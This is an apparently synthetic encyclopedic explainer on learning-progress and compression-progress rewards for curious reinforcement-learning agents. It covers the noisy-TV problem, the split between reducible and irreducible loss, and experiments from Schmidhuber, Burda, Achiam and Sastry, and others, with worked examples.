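# Learning-progress rewards and whether they track what can be learned about a target distribution

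## What it means to reward an agent for learning

A learning-progress reward is a reward that an artificial agent receives when its model of its environment becomes better at prediction, measured by a fall in the model's error. It is meant to make the agent seek out experience it can still learn from, and pass over both what it already knows and what nobody could predict. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber traces the idea to work from 1991 and treats it as a basis for curiosity, science and art.

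### Agents, rewards and world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the full condition of the environment, an observation is the part of it that the agent perceives, and a policy is the rule that selects the agent's actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

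Most rewards come from the task, such as points in a game or a bonus for reaching an exit. These extrinsic rewards work well when they are frequent, but when they are rare, an agent may never find one to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, saw this happen in a simulated maze of nine rooms. When the only reward was one point for reaching the room farthest from the start, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. When they added an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Designers usually combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, and they can set the extrinsic weight to zero to train an agent on curiosity alone.

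The intrinsic rewards here are based on a world model, the agent's learned predictor of what follows an action in a given situation. Suppose the model assigns a probability to every possible next observation. Its log loss on one step, also called surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observation that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and 0 bits if it was one. Many systems, including Burda and colleagues', use squared error instead. For a model whose forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, squared error equals log loss up to constants.

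### Noise, reducible loss and learnability

A high loss can mean that the model is poor, or that the event was hard for anyone to call. Information theory separates the two. The entropy of a source, H(p), is the average surprisal of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the average extra surprisal that a forecaster incurs by using probabilities q when the truth is p, and it is zero only when the two agree. Together they make up the whole of the expected loss:

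expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

This identity is exact for any model, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out. Its first term is the loss of the best possible predictor, and no amount of data or training can bring a model's loss below it. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) named the two parts in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained increasingly large networks on images, video and mathematics problems, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve towards a constant. They called this constant the irreducible loss, which they interpreted as the entropy of the data, and called the loss above it the reducible loss.

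Suppose a model predicts the tosses of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and initially gives heads a probability of one half on both. Its expected loss is 1 bit per toss on either coin. On the fair coin, all of that loss is irreducible noise. The biased coin has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, so the model can still reduce its loss there by about 0.53 bits per toss. The main problem with using error itself as the reward is that the current loss is the same for both coins, even though the model can improve on only one of them.

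The floor is also hard to locate because it depends on what the predictor sees. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the lowest loss a language model can reach on the next word or word fragment is a property of the text, and that it falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The floor is even harder to measure. Henighan and colleagues could fit one for small images but got no meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language. Even where the fit worked, their interpretation of the fitted constant as the floor assumes that a large enough network could match the data exactly.

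Reducible does not yet mean learnable. The KL term measures the distance to a perfect predictor, and a real learner, with a network of some size and a limited supply of data and computing time, may never get close. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) accordingly splits the reducible error into a part due to finite data and a part due to a finite model. For an agent, what counts is the portion it can actually remove. The learnability of a source, for a given learner and a given budget of data and computation, is therefore:

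learnability = loss now − lowest loss the learner can reach within the budget

This figure can never exceed the reducible loss and may be much smaller. It depends on the learner as well as the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an extreme example from cryptography, the pseudorandom generator, which is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Anyone who holds the seed can predict the string perfectly. The string has no more entropy than the seed, so in principle nearly all the loss of a model that guesses at random is reducible. Yet without the seed, no algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Schmidhuber gives the example of pi. A short program computes every digit, but a simple statistical learner that looks at a window of recent digits does no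 better than guessing.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) base the design of *Curiosity-Critic* on this dependence. They measure a model's error against the error that the same architecture and training method would still have at the end of training. That baseline contains the true noise plus whatever this particular model cannot learn. They describe the error above the baseline as "learnable not just in principle but in practice".

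### The noisy TV

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's current prediction loss. Schmidhuber built a system with this reward in 1990. He assumed that predictions would improve wherever they were bad, an assumption he later described as optimistic.

Agents rewarded only for prediction error often do better than random play at games. Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and never showed them the score. With either of two ways of encoding the screen, the agents outscored a random player in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, every hit leaves a more complicated and so less predictable pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the opening screen, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. The agent therefore earned more reward by staying alive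 and hitting bricks. The researchers suspected that game designers arrange their games so that novelty and points tend to coincide. In a few games, where the two do not coincide, the agent did worse than random play.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction loss fails when the outcomes of its actions are random. Even a perfect model then keeps incurring a loss equal to the entropy of the outcomes, and the agent keeps collecting that loss as reward, so it will seek out the most random thing it can find. This failure is called the noisy TV problem, after the standard example of a television that shows static or flips between channels. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on somewhere in the environment from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. The second is worse in one respect, because the agent can produce the noise at any time.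 An agent can also get stuck without true randomness, because a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or a partial view of the environment can keep the error just as high.

None of the games showed this effect, so Burda and colleagues created it by putting a television into the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both encodings. In long enough runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, but they also earned a point for reaching it. An agent with only the error reward lacks that incentive.

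Bhaskara and Wang tested agents in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, which a model can learn. In the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested each agent's world model on the learnable half. The agent rewarded for prediction error had stopped going there within the first few thousand steps, and its model's average error was 7.11. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the model had learned almost nothing. The model of an agent that moved at random had an error of 2.35. The grid slightly favors random movement, because it has no walls and a drifting agent soon crosses into the learnable half, but this effect is too small to explain the gap.

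### Paying for the fall in error

Schmidhuber's 1991 fix was to reward the change in the error instead of its level. The agent's reward is the loss of an earlier version of its world model minus the loss of a later version. This difference is zero on a source the model has mastered, where the loss stays low, and on pure noise, where the loss stays high. The agent is rewarded only on sources where its model is improving.

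The split of the loss into two parts explains why this ought to work. If both losses are averages over the same data, the entropy appears in each and cancels:

(H + KL before) − (H + KL after) = KL before − KL after

So the agent never needs to know the floor, which is fortunate given how hard the floor is to measure.

Schmidhuber illustrates this with an environment of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent's predictor can easily learn, and every blue box holds a white-noise generator. An agent rewarded for prediction error would end up at the blue boxes, where the error never goes down. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives reward at a red box while it is learning the pattern and has nothing to gain at a blue box, so it only has to find the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. The agent can also learn where progress is likely.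 After making progress in several red boxes, it can expect progress in ones it has never opened.

The same logic works for choosing training examples without an agent. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) scores each example by the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a second model trained on separate data. Examples the first model already predicts well score low because their current loss is low, and examples with wrong or ambiguous labels score low because the second model also has a high loss on them.

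Rewarding an agent for learning presupposes a model that changes. Most of today's language-model agents act with fixed weights. New text enters their context, but the function that turns context into predictions stays the same. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents therefore explore randomly and should not be called curious. They leave open whether some of the required learning could happen within the context.

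When the model does learn, the repair can work well. Hou and colleagues tested a learning-progress reward on a simulated car in a valley, counting how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car visited. They then added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. An agent with a prediction-error reward visited 91 per cent of the combinations without the noise and 13 per cent with it. The learning-progress agent fell only from 77 to 67 per cent, the best result under noise. Without noise, however, four of the six other methods visited more combinations than it did, so the protection may reduce exploration when there is no noise. The averages are based on five runs each.

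The argument for the repair is about averages over a fixed dataset, but a working agent sees only one observation at a time, and its actions influence which ones it sees. How much of the argument still applies to such an agent depends on the answers to three questions.

If an agent measures its progress on one noisy observation, the error may drop even when the model has learned nothing useful. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent rewarded for the one-step drop in error finished at 2.94, far better than the 7.11 of the agent rewarded for the error itself but worse than random wandering.

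The agent measures its progress on the experience it happens to collect, but its designer may need good predictions on other data. Finzi and colleagues stress a similar limit of their own measure, which captures how much structure a learner can extract from data but not whether that structure helps with any particular task.

Maximising the fall may not yield a good policy, because the agent's own learning keeps changing the reward. The reward from a source shrinks as the agent learns it, though it may first rise when something that looked random begins to make sense. Schmidhuber concedes that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee optimal behaviour under these conditions.

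## Schmidhuber's compression progress

Schmidhuber's full definition of the reward measures progress on everything the agent has ever seen, so that no single noisy observation can decide it. The agent stores every action, observation and reward of its life in one growing history, and goes on training its world model on that history. Write C(p, h) for the cost of a model p on a history h, where a lower cost means a better model. Then

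intrinsic reward at t+1 = C(old model, history to t+1) − C(new model, history to t+1)

The old model has trained only on the history up to t, while the new model has also trained on observation t+1. Schmidhuber calls the plain difference between the two costs the most obvious comparison, but allows others. When the cost is measured in bits, the reward is the number of bits the update saves, hence the name compression progress.

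### Two models, one history

Both losses must be measured on the same data. Suppose the agent instead scored each model on what it was observing at the time. Schmidhuber's standard examples of data with nothing to learn in them are a dark room and a screen of white noise. An agent that walked from the screen into the dark room would see its loss drop from very high to almost nothing, and would collect a large reward although its model had not improved. Walking back would give it an equally large negative reward. If both models are scored on the same stored data, the difference measures the effect of the update, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) puts it. This is also the condition under which the entropy of the data cancels in the subtraction.

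A window of recent observations would also meet that condition and take much less computation. Schmidhuber objects that a decline in performance on earlier parts of the history may then go unnoticed. For example, a small network might be able to store the pattern of only one room, so that learning room B erases room A. If the network is scored only on recent data, the agent earns the full reward for learning a room on every visit and can move back and forth between the two rooms forever. Scoring the network on the whole history would count the decline on A against the gain on B.

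The long history also dampens noise. Oudeyer and colleagues, who work on robots that learn as children do, had objected that comparing a model just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance. Schmidhuber answers that the problem disappears if the agent always measures performance on the entire history. A simple case bears this out, at least for a simple model. Let the model predict each observation as the average of all earlier ones, and let the cost be the summed squared error. The difference between the two costs then works out as

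reward = (new observation − old average)² ÷ number of observations so far

On pure noise, the numerator of this fraction keeps its typical size while the denominator grows, so after a thousand observations the reward for a surprise is a thousandth of its squared size. The reward from noise fades but never quite reaches zero. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) shows that the reward also cannot be negative for the best linear predictor in general. This is because the new model is by construction the best fit to the history on which the agent scores it. A neural network trained in small steps is not guaranteed to fit that history best, so its reward is not guaranteed to stay above zero.

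Scoring on the whole history requires storing all of it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, considers this realistic and gives a rough calculation for people. If half of the brain's synapses stored raw data at six bits each, they could record around 100,000 bits per second over a lifetime of about three billion seconds, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. He also explicitly makes a more important assumption, that a better explanation of the past helps to predict the future, and concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity does harm.

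### What the cost counts

The most direct choice of C is the summed squared error of the model's predictions over the whole history, including its predictions of rewards and of the agent's own actions. Its weakness is that a model can reach zero error by storing the history and reading it back. How much damage this does becomes clear when one adds up the rewards over a lifetime. For any cost that simply sums the losses on single observations, almost everything cancels and leaves

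total reward = losses on each observation as it arrived − losses of the final model on the whole history

A model that memorizes all its observations has no loss when re-evaluated on them, so its agent is rewarded for all of its original surprise, including its surprise at noise. The agent can therefore still be drawn to unpredictable noise, which is the noisy-TV problem.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to count the bits needed to write down the predictor as well as the bits needed to correct its mistakes, so that the two together reproduce the history exactly. This is the principle of minimum description length, a standard guard against overfitting. If the model is a three-dimensional simulation of the agent's surroundings, for instance, the total includes the bits for every polygon and surface texture, plus the bits for every deviation between the simulation and what the agent saw.

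In this example, one sequence of 800 binary symbols repeats the same eight-symbol block a hundred times, and another of the same length comes from tossing a fair coin. The old model treats every symbol as a coin toss and takes 20 bits to write down (the program sizes here are made up). For each sequence, the update finds a model that predicts every symbol correctly.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for corrections | Total bits | Squared error |
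|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, on either sequence | 20 | 800 | 820 | 200 |
| "Repeat these eight symbols", on the repeating sequence | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Stored copy, on the coin tosses | 820 | 0 | 820 | 0 |

When progress is measured by squared error, both updates earn 200, so the agent has no reason to prefer the pattern to the noise. When it is measured in bits, the pattern earns 760 and the stored copy earns nothing. A model also gains nothing by fitting a small chance imbalance in the tosses. If 420 of the 800 tosses came up heads, the model could raise its probability of heads to 0.525 and save about 1.4 bits on the tosses, but storing the new probability at a useful precision would take about five bits, so the total number of bits would go up.

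The history cannot be compressed below the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method computes that length, and most practical predictors compress the history far less than this limit allows. Schmidhuber accepts this because the reward only requires the agent to compare two models it has.

The last of the three costs adds the logarithm of the time the model takes to recompute the history. With base-2 logarithms, halving the running time lowers the cost by one bit, and a model that runs a thousand times slower must save about ten bits elsewhere to reach the same cost. In the example above, the model that uses the repeating pattern would still have the lower cost after almost any slowdown. The added term counts the time to run a model but not the time to find it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*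 (2026) points out that compression progress, learning progress and information gain all omit the computation used to find an improvement, because they measure the improvement only afterwards. It also notes that learning progress and information gain usually ignore the size of the model. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a proposal that adopts Schmidhuber's reward, subtracts a separate term for computation, including the computation used for learning.

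### Acting while the model improves

In the 2006 version, the agent acts, observes, scores the old model, trains, scores the new model, computes the reward and updates its policy, in that order, at each step. Scoring a model on t observations takes t predictions, so every step takes longer than the one before. If the model can process 1,000 stored observations a second, then after a million steps one scoring takes about 17 minutes, and each update needs two. This delay is workable only in an environment that can be paused, such as a simulation.

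Schmidhuber therefore lets two processes run side by side. The controller, which is the part of the agent that selects actions, keeps acting and observing. At each step it checks whether a curiosity reward has arrived, counts zero if none has, and updates its policy. Meanwhile the compressor, his name for the world model in this role, goes through a slower cycle:

1. Set aside the current model as the old model, and take the history as it stands at this moment.
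2. Score the old model on that history.
3. Train on that history to obtain a new and, with luck, better model.
4. Score the new model on the same history.
5. Send the difference to the controller as a reward, and start again.

Each of the middle steps may take many time steps, and Schmidhuber suggests that the agent could do some of the work while it "sleeps". The agent doesn't process what it observes during a cycle until the next one.

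The drawback is that the reward reaches the controller long after the observations that made the improvement possible, when the agent may be doing something quite different. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives most of the credit to recent actions. If it discounts later rewards by 1% per step, an action gets credit for less than 0.01% of a reward that arrives 1,000 steps later. Schmidhuber's formal theory omits discounting, on the general ground that it distorts the real rewards. To help with the delay, he proposes extra controller inputs that mark when a scoring begins. He still describes the delay as a heavy burden on the learning algorithm, and points to algorithms that can handle it in theory.

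The agent can receive a reward without moving, because the compressor can find a better description of old data. Schmidhuber counts this as one of two legitimate ways of making progress, the other being to collect new data. He lets some of the controller's actions start the compressor's training process so that the controller can learn when training is worthwhile.

### The systems of 1990, 1991 and 1995

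Schmidhuber wrote this theory down years after building his first curious agents, which had to run on early-1990s computers. In 2006 he knew of no experiment, including his own, that had scored a model on its whole history. The early systems are best understood as approximations that each drop a different part of the definition.

The 1990 system bases its curiosity reward only on the old model's error on the latest observation. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* adds reinforcement whenever the model's expectations and reality disagree. Both the model and the controller were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier inputs, and the controller learned by tracing through the model how its actions would affect later rewards. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the original paper as saying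 there was "no need for devising a separate system" for curiosity. Because the reward did not depend on whether the error was going down, the agent had no protection against noise.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, returned to rewarding improvement, but without going back over the history. He added a confidence network, which learns to predict the size of the world model's error in a given situation. After each step, the agent's reward is the change in the confidence network's output caused by its latest update. In a noisy situation the typical error stays the same, the confidence network learns to predict it, and the changes cancel out over time.

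He tested this in a small two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were fixed and others random. The test counted the world model's error only on the fixed reactions, the part it could learn. That error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, the only method he used for comparison. The design does not measure progress directly. The agent receives only the change in an estimate for the current situation, and an untrained confidence network's output will change a good deal before the world model has improved at all.

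The 1991 paper also describes a variant that predicts the model's changes directly. A network called H learns how much training will change the world model's output in a given situation, and the size of H's prediction is the reward. In the earlier example of the two coins, suppose the model shifts its probability of heads by 2% of the gap between that probability and each outcome. Starting from one half, each head raises the probability by 0.01 and each tail lowers it by 0.01. For the fair coin these changes average zero, so the reward is zero once H has learned this. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time they average +0.008, and the average shrinks to zero as the model approaches 0.9. The reward therefore favors the learnable coin without a second scoring. But H predicts only how much the model will change, not whether it will improve, so a model that drifted steadily in the wrong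 direction would produce just as much reward.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, replaced the world-model network with a table. For each state and action, the agent counts the next states it has observed and uses their relative frequencies as estimated probabilities. The reward is how far one more observation moves these estimates. They proposed three measures: the sum of the absolute changes, the change in entropy, and the KL divergence of the new estimates from the old ones. Schmidhuber's later accounts mention only the KL version. Measured in bits, the KL divergence is the expected saving per observation under the new model, and it is not checked against stored data. Skipping that check means the computation per step depends on the number of possible next states and does not grow with the agent's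 age.

Storck and colleagues state that all three measures shrink in proportion to 1/n after n observations. This looks wrong for the KL version. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions scales with the square of the difference between them, so it should shrink roughly as 1/n², and a KL reward will shrink faster than one based on the sum of absolute changes.

Their published tables omit the KL version and report the other two. In the larger test world, with 100 states and 100 actions, one state had random outcomes and the rest were fully predictable. The true entropy of the world's transitions was about 460.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Random exploration needed 1.6 billion steps before the agent's own estimate reached 459, while the agent with the entropy reward needed 26 million. In the smaller world of ten states, the curious agent's estimates after 1,024 steps were more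 than twenty times as far from the truth as those of random exploration, and they became more accurate than random exploration's only between 8,192 and 16,384 steps.

The reward is meant to steer agents away from noise, but it sent this agent straight to the only random state because the agent had to learn the probabilities of the outcomes there. The reward faded as the counts settled. A transition that always has the same outcome never earns anything, because the reward for a first visit is set to zero and the estimate does not change after that. Such an agent therefore has no incentive to discover a fixed fact. It also treats every state and action separately, so it cannot earn anything for noticing that two of them follow the same rule, or that events come in a certain order.

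### Easily learnable, for a given predictor

Schmidhuber's example of pi shows that counting is a weak way to look for patterns. He assumes that every block of digits appears in pi as often as it would in a random sequence, so the loss of a predictor with a limited window stays at about 3.32 bits per digit. An agent with such a predictor gets no more reward from a million digits of pi than from a million random digits. If an agent's compressor instead searches through programs and finds one a few thousand bits long that generates the digits, the agent saves about 3.3 million bits in a single update, then gets no further reward from pi.

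The reward a source offers depends as much on the predictor and its training method as on the source. Schmidhuber makes the same point with music. In his account, twelve-tone pieces appeal less to most listeners than pop songs do because their structure is harder to pick up, and listeners who have studied the style tend to enjoy them more. In work from 1997 to 2002, he tried to go beyond statistical predictors with a system in which two opposing modules wrote programs as experiments and bet intrinsic reward on the results. It was also the only one of his early systems that took the computing effort of learning into account.

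The word "easily" also matters, because the agent has a limited life and limited computing power. A regularity that it can learn in an hour is worth more to it than an equally large one that takes a year. Already in 1991, one of Schmidhuber's aims was a system that would solve easy problems before hard ones. The agent should also give up on data whose patterns take more effort to find than other patterns would.

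This preference makes the reward similar to learnability, defined earlier as the gap between a learner's present loss and the lowest loss it can reach within its budget. Both depend on the learner, and both are zero for noise. But learnability covers all the progress still to come, while the reward registers progress as it happens. An agent with a capable compressor could remove nearly all of its loss on the digits of pi, but it receives no reward from them until its search finds the right program. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* argues for this reason that a useful criterion has to predict future progress from past experience. Schmidhuber leaves that prediction to the controller, which learns from past rewards where to expect more. Since pi gives it no rewards before the program is found, the controller may well move on too early.

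## Achiam and Sastry's k-step learning progress

Schmidhuber looked for ways to measure a model's improvement. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead wanted to estimate what the model still gets wrong, and learning progress was one of their two ways to do so. Their agents were neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, mostly in tasks where random actions seldom lead to extrinsic reward. The bonus had to be fast enough to compute for millions of transitions, each made up of a state, the agent's action in it and the state that follows. Their version of learning progress therefore omits the lifetime history and the model's bit count, and compares two versions of the same network on one new transition.

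### Two estimates of the same gap

Let P be the true probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, and let Q be the model's probabilities. Achiam and Sastry would ideally give the agent a bonus of KL(P ‖ Q), averaged over the states and actions its policy leads to. This is the reducible loss from the first section. The model can match P only where the agent has gathered data, so the divergence should be larger in unfamiliar places, and the bonus should draw the agent towards them. For a single transition, the bonus would be log P − log Q for the next state. The agent can't compute this bonus because P is unknown.

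One way out is to ignore the entropy of P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = expected surprisal − H(P) ≈ expected surprisal

The bonus is then −log Q, the surprisal of what happened. Achiam and Sastry consider this approximation reasonable when the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth. Aubret and colleagues describe it as assuming the environment is deterministic.

Dropping the entropy term needs more care when a robot's position varies continuously, because a deterministic transition then has an entropy of minus infinity and an infinite divergence from any Gaussian prediction. Achiam and Sastry argue that the term can still be dropped because it is the same for every policy. It is safer to assume that every transition has the same tiny amount of noise. The entropy is then finite and equal for all transitions, so dropping it does not change which transitions get higher rewards.

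The other way out uses a second model. Let Q′ be the model after k further updates. Adding and subtracting log Q′ gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ Q′) + average of (log Q′ − log Q)

where the average is over outcomes drawn from P. The first term on the right is never negative, so the second can never exceed the divergence on the left. It is a lower bound, and the agent can estimate it without knowing P, because the environment supplies the outcomes. The bonus for one transition is

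k-step learning progress = log probability under the current model − log probability under the model from k updates earlier

Here k counts model updates, not environment steps. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (Seurin, Strub and colleagues, 2021) blurs this distinction by describing the reward as using predictions across several time steps.

The lower bound applies to the older model, which the agent has already replaced when it computes the bonus, but surprisal uses the current model.

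### What the lower bound leaves out

The dropped term, KL(P ‖ Q′), is the error that remains after the k updates. Suppose the old model's divergence is 2 bits on one transition and 4 bits on another, and the updates reduce these to 0.2 and 3.9 bits. The ideal bonus would equal the old divergences, 2 and 4 bits, but the learning-progress bonus is 1.8 and 0.1 bits, which reverses the order. The bound is loosest where the model is badly wrong and cannot yet improve, so the reward is higher for transitions that are easy to learn.

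Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on why the second transition improved so little. If this network could never learn the transition, the low reward is right, and the ideal bonus would have kept the agent there with nothing to learn. If the network is just slow to learn it, the agent may leave too early. The reward is 0.1 bits in both cases. Surprisal overstates what can be learned because it includes the entropy and anything else the learner can't remove, while learning progress leaves out whatever the learner could still remove later.

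Aubret and colleagues note that the later model approaches the true dynamics as it trains on more data, provided that it can represent them. In that limit the dropped term vanishes and the bound becomes exact, which is an argument for a large k. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that with a small k the agent may give up on hard transitions, such as those where the next state has a very sharp distribution, while with a large k the reward overestimates the progress still to come. They also note that the agent has to store all the intermediate models, which they consider impractical beyond k = 3 for deep networks. Achiam and Sastry could try k = 10 because their models had only one or two layers of at most 64 units.

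### The algorithm, line by line

Each iteration of the algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of experience, between 5,000 and 50,000 steps depending on the task.
2. Add the new transitions to a replay memory, which holds up to five million transitions for the robot tasks and one million for Atari, and discards the oldest first.
3. Compute the bonus for each new transition with the current model, and add it to the extrinsic reward. Learning progress also needs the model from k updates earlier.
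4. Rescale the bonuses by their average over the batch.
5. Update the policy on the combined rewards.
6. Update the model on a sample from the replay memory.

The new transitions enter the memory in step 2, but the model does not train on them until step 6, after the agent has received its rewards. So neither of the two models has trained on the transitions that determine the bonus. The bonus measures how much training on earlier data has improved the model's predictions of new transitions.

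This affects which actions get credit. Suppose k is 1 and the agent first enters a room in iteration 10. Neither the current model nor its predecessor has trained on data from the room, so any difference between their predictions there is a side effect of training on other data and can be positive or negative. The policy update therefore does little to encourage the agent to return. The model trains on data from the room only after that update. If the agent happens to return in iteration 11, it receives a reward for the model's improvement, but the credit goes to the actions of iteration 11 and not to those that found the room.

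With k = 10, the agent can collect the reward for that same improvement in every iteration from 11 to 20. This gives it more chances to return to the room by chance, but it also keeps earning reward for something the model learned up to ten updates ago. Kim and colleagues point out that the reward assumes past gain is an estimate of future gain. The estimate works while the model is partway through learning a source, but it is too low at the first visit, when the model has everything to gain, and too high just after the model has mastered the source.

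The replay memory can lengthen the delay. In most tasks, the model trains on 5,000 transitions sampled from the whole memory. After 100 iterations of 5,000 steps, the newest batch makes up 1% of the memory, so a uniform sample contains about 50 of its transitions. The model will therefore improve slowly after a discovery late in training, and the reward for that discovery will be correspondingly small.

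Surprisal has no such delay, since a state that the model did not expect earns a high bonus on the first visit. Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019), in *VASE*, argue that any measure of surprise must let the agent register surprise as soon as it observes a new state, without first updating its beliefs. They object to Bayesian surprise because it compares beliefs before and after an observation. The objection applies more strongly to the algorithm above, where the update comes after the reward.

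### Small model steps and rescaled bonuses

In step 6, the model minimizes its average surprisal on the sample plus a penalty on large weights. Achiam and Sastry also limit how far its predictions can move in one update by capping the average KL divergence between the new predictions and the old ones, at 0.001 for most of the robot tasks and 0.01 for Atari. The algorithm computes a single step and checks that it stays within the cap and does not make the fit worse. If the step fails, the algorithm tries shorter ones, and if none passes, it leaves the model unchanged.

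The cap makes the lower bound looser. Suppose a model predicts one number with a bell curve of fixed width, and the true value lies three standard deviations from the center. This error adds 4.5 nats to the loss. If the cap of 0.001 applies to this prediction alone, each update can move the center by about 0.045 standard deviations. One update then removes about 0.13 nats, or 3% of the error, and ten updates in the right direction remove about 1.24 nats. With k = 1, the term that drops out therefore contains nearly all of what the reward is meant to estimate.

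The weight η on the bonus changes from batch to batch:

η = η₀ ÷ max(1, size of the average bonus in the batch)

The constant η₀ was 0.001 on most robot tasks and 0.005 on Atari. If the bonuses average more than 1, the formula shrinks them until their average is η₀, so that they don't overwhelm the extrinsic reward, but it never enlarges small ones. Surprisal adds up over every dimension of the state, so it can easily exceed 1, while one-step progress under a tight cap may well stay below it. In that case, the two scaled rewards differ in average size during training.

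This probably matters less than it seems. The policy updates use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which moves the policy by a set amount in the direction that most increases the expected reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes neither the direction nor the length of that step. So until the agent finds its first extrinsic reward, a weak bonus moves the policy as far as a strong one. If the weak bonus is mostly sampling noise, the policy moves just as far, but in a mostly arbitrary direction.

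The last adjustment is for games in which the agent can die. Surprisal can be negative for continuous quantities, because a narrow bell curve can have a density above one, and learning progress is negative whenever an update has made a prediction worse. If the average bonus is negative, each additional step lowers the agent's total reward on average, so the agent can do better by dying early. Achiam and Sastry therefore add a constant to all bonuses when needed to keep their mean from being negative. This preserves the differences between transitions but moves the zero point. If the mean was −0.2 and the constant raises it to zero, a transition on which the model learned nothing now earns 0.2.

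### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and Sastry tested the two bonuses on five tasks with simulated bodies and on four Atari games, with ten runs of each method. In MountainCar, a car earns a reward only when it escapes a valley. In CartpoleSwingup, a cart must swing a pole upright. HalfCheetah and Swimmer are jointed bodies that earn nothing until they travel a certain distance, and SwimmerGather adds pellets that the swimmer must collect. In the Atari games, the agents read the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of the screen.

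| Task | TRPO without a bonus | With learning progress | With surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | median score of zero | weak; bonus fell to zero | good |
| CartpoleSwingup | median score of zero | successful with k = 1 | good |
| HalfCheetah | median score of zero | successful with k = 1 | good |
| Swimmer | median score of zero | too little exploration | good |
| SwimmerGather | median score of zero | not tested | good |
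| Pong | succeeded | no improvement | no improvement |
| BankHeist | slowest | scores above 1,000 almost 20% sooner | scores above 1,000 10% sooner |
| Freeway | 6 of 10 runs found rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Venture | poor | much better | best, usually above 500 |

Surprisal was more consistent than learning progress. Achiam and Sastry ran SwimmerGather only with bonuses that had worked on Swimmer, so they never tested learning progress on the hardest robot task. Learning progress did much worse with k = 10 than with k = 1 on the robot tasks, and about the same on Atari. They found no explanation for this, and their derivation gives no reason to expect it, since more updates should bring the later model closer to the truth. Rewards for old improvements could explain the poor results on the robot tasks, but they should then have done some harm on Atari too.

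Some of the differences are too small to be strong evidence that one bonus is better. On Freeway, two of the twenty runs with a bonus failed, and both used learning progress. If the two bonuses were equally good, both failures would be learning-progress runs about 24% of the time. Learning progress was faster on BankHeist, but that comparison also uses only ten runs per method.

They also compared their results with those of VIME, a method that estimates Bayesian surprise with a more complex network. Agents using either surprisal or one-step progress learned HalfCheetah faster than VIME's agents had, but they got stuck more often on CartpoleSwingup. The main advantage over VIME was shorter computing time. Over 15 iterations of HalfCheetah, VIME's bonus added 270 seconds, and surprisal added 92.

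According to Achiam and Sastry, the method failed on MountainCar because the model converged so early that the bonus became exactly zero. The rule for model updates could explain this. If no step improves the fit, the model stays the same, and with k = 1 the agent then compares the model with an identical copy. The model may have learned only the part of the valley that the car had already visited. But with no bonus anywhere, the agent had no incentive to go farther, so it collected no new data that could have restarted the model's learning.

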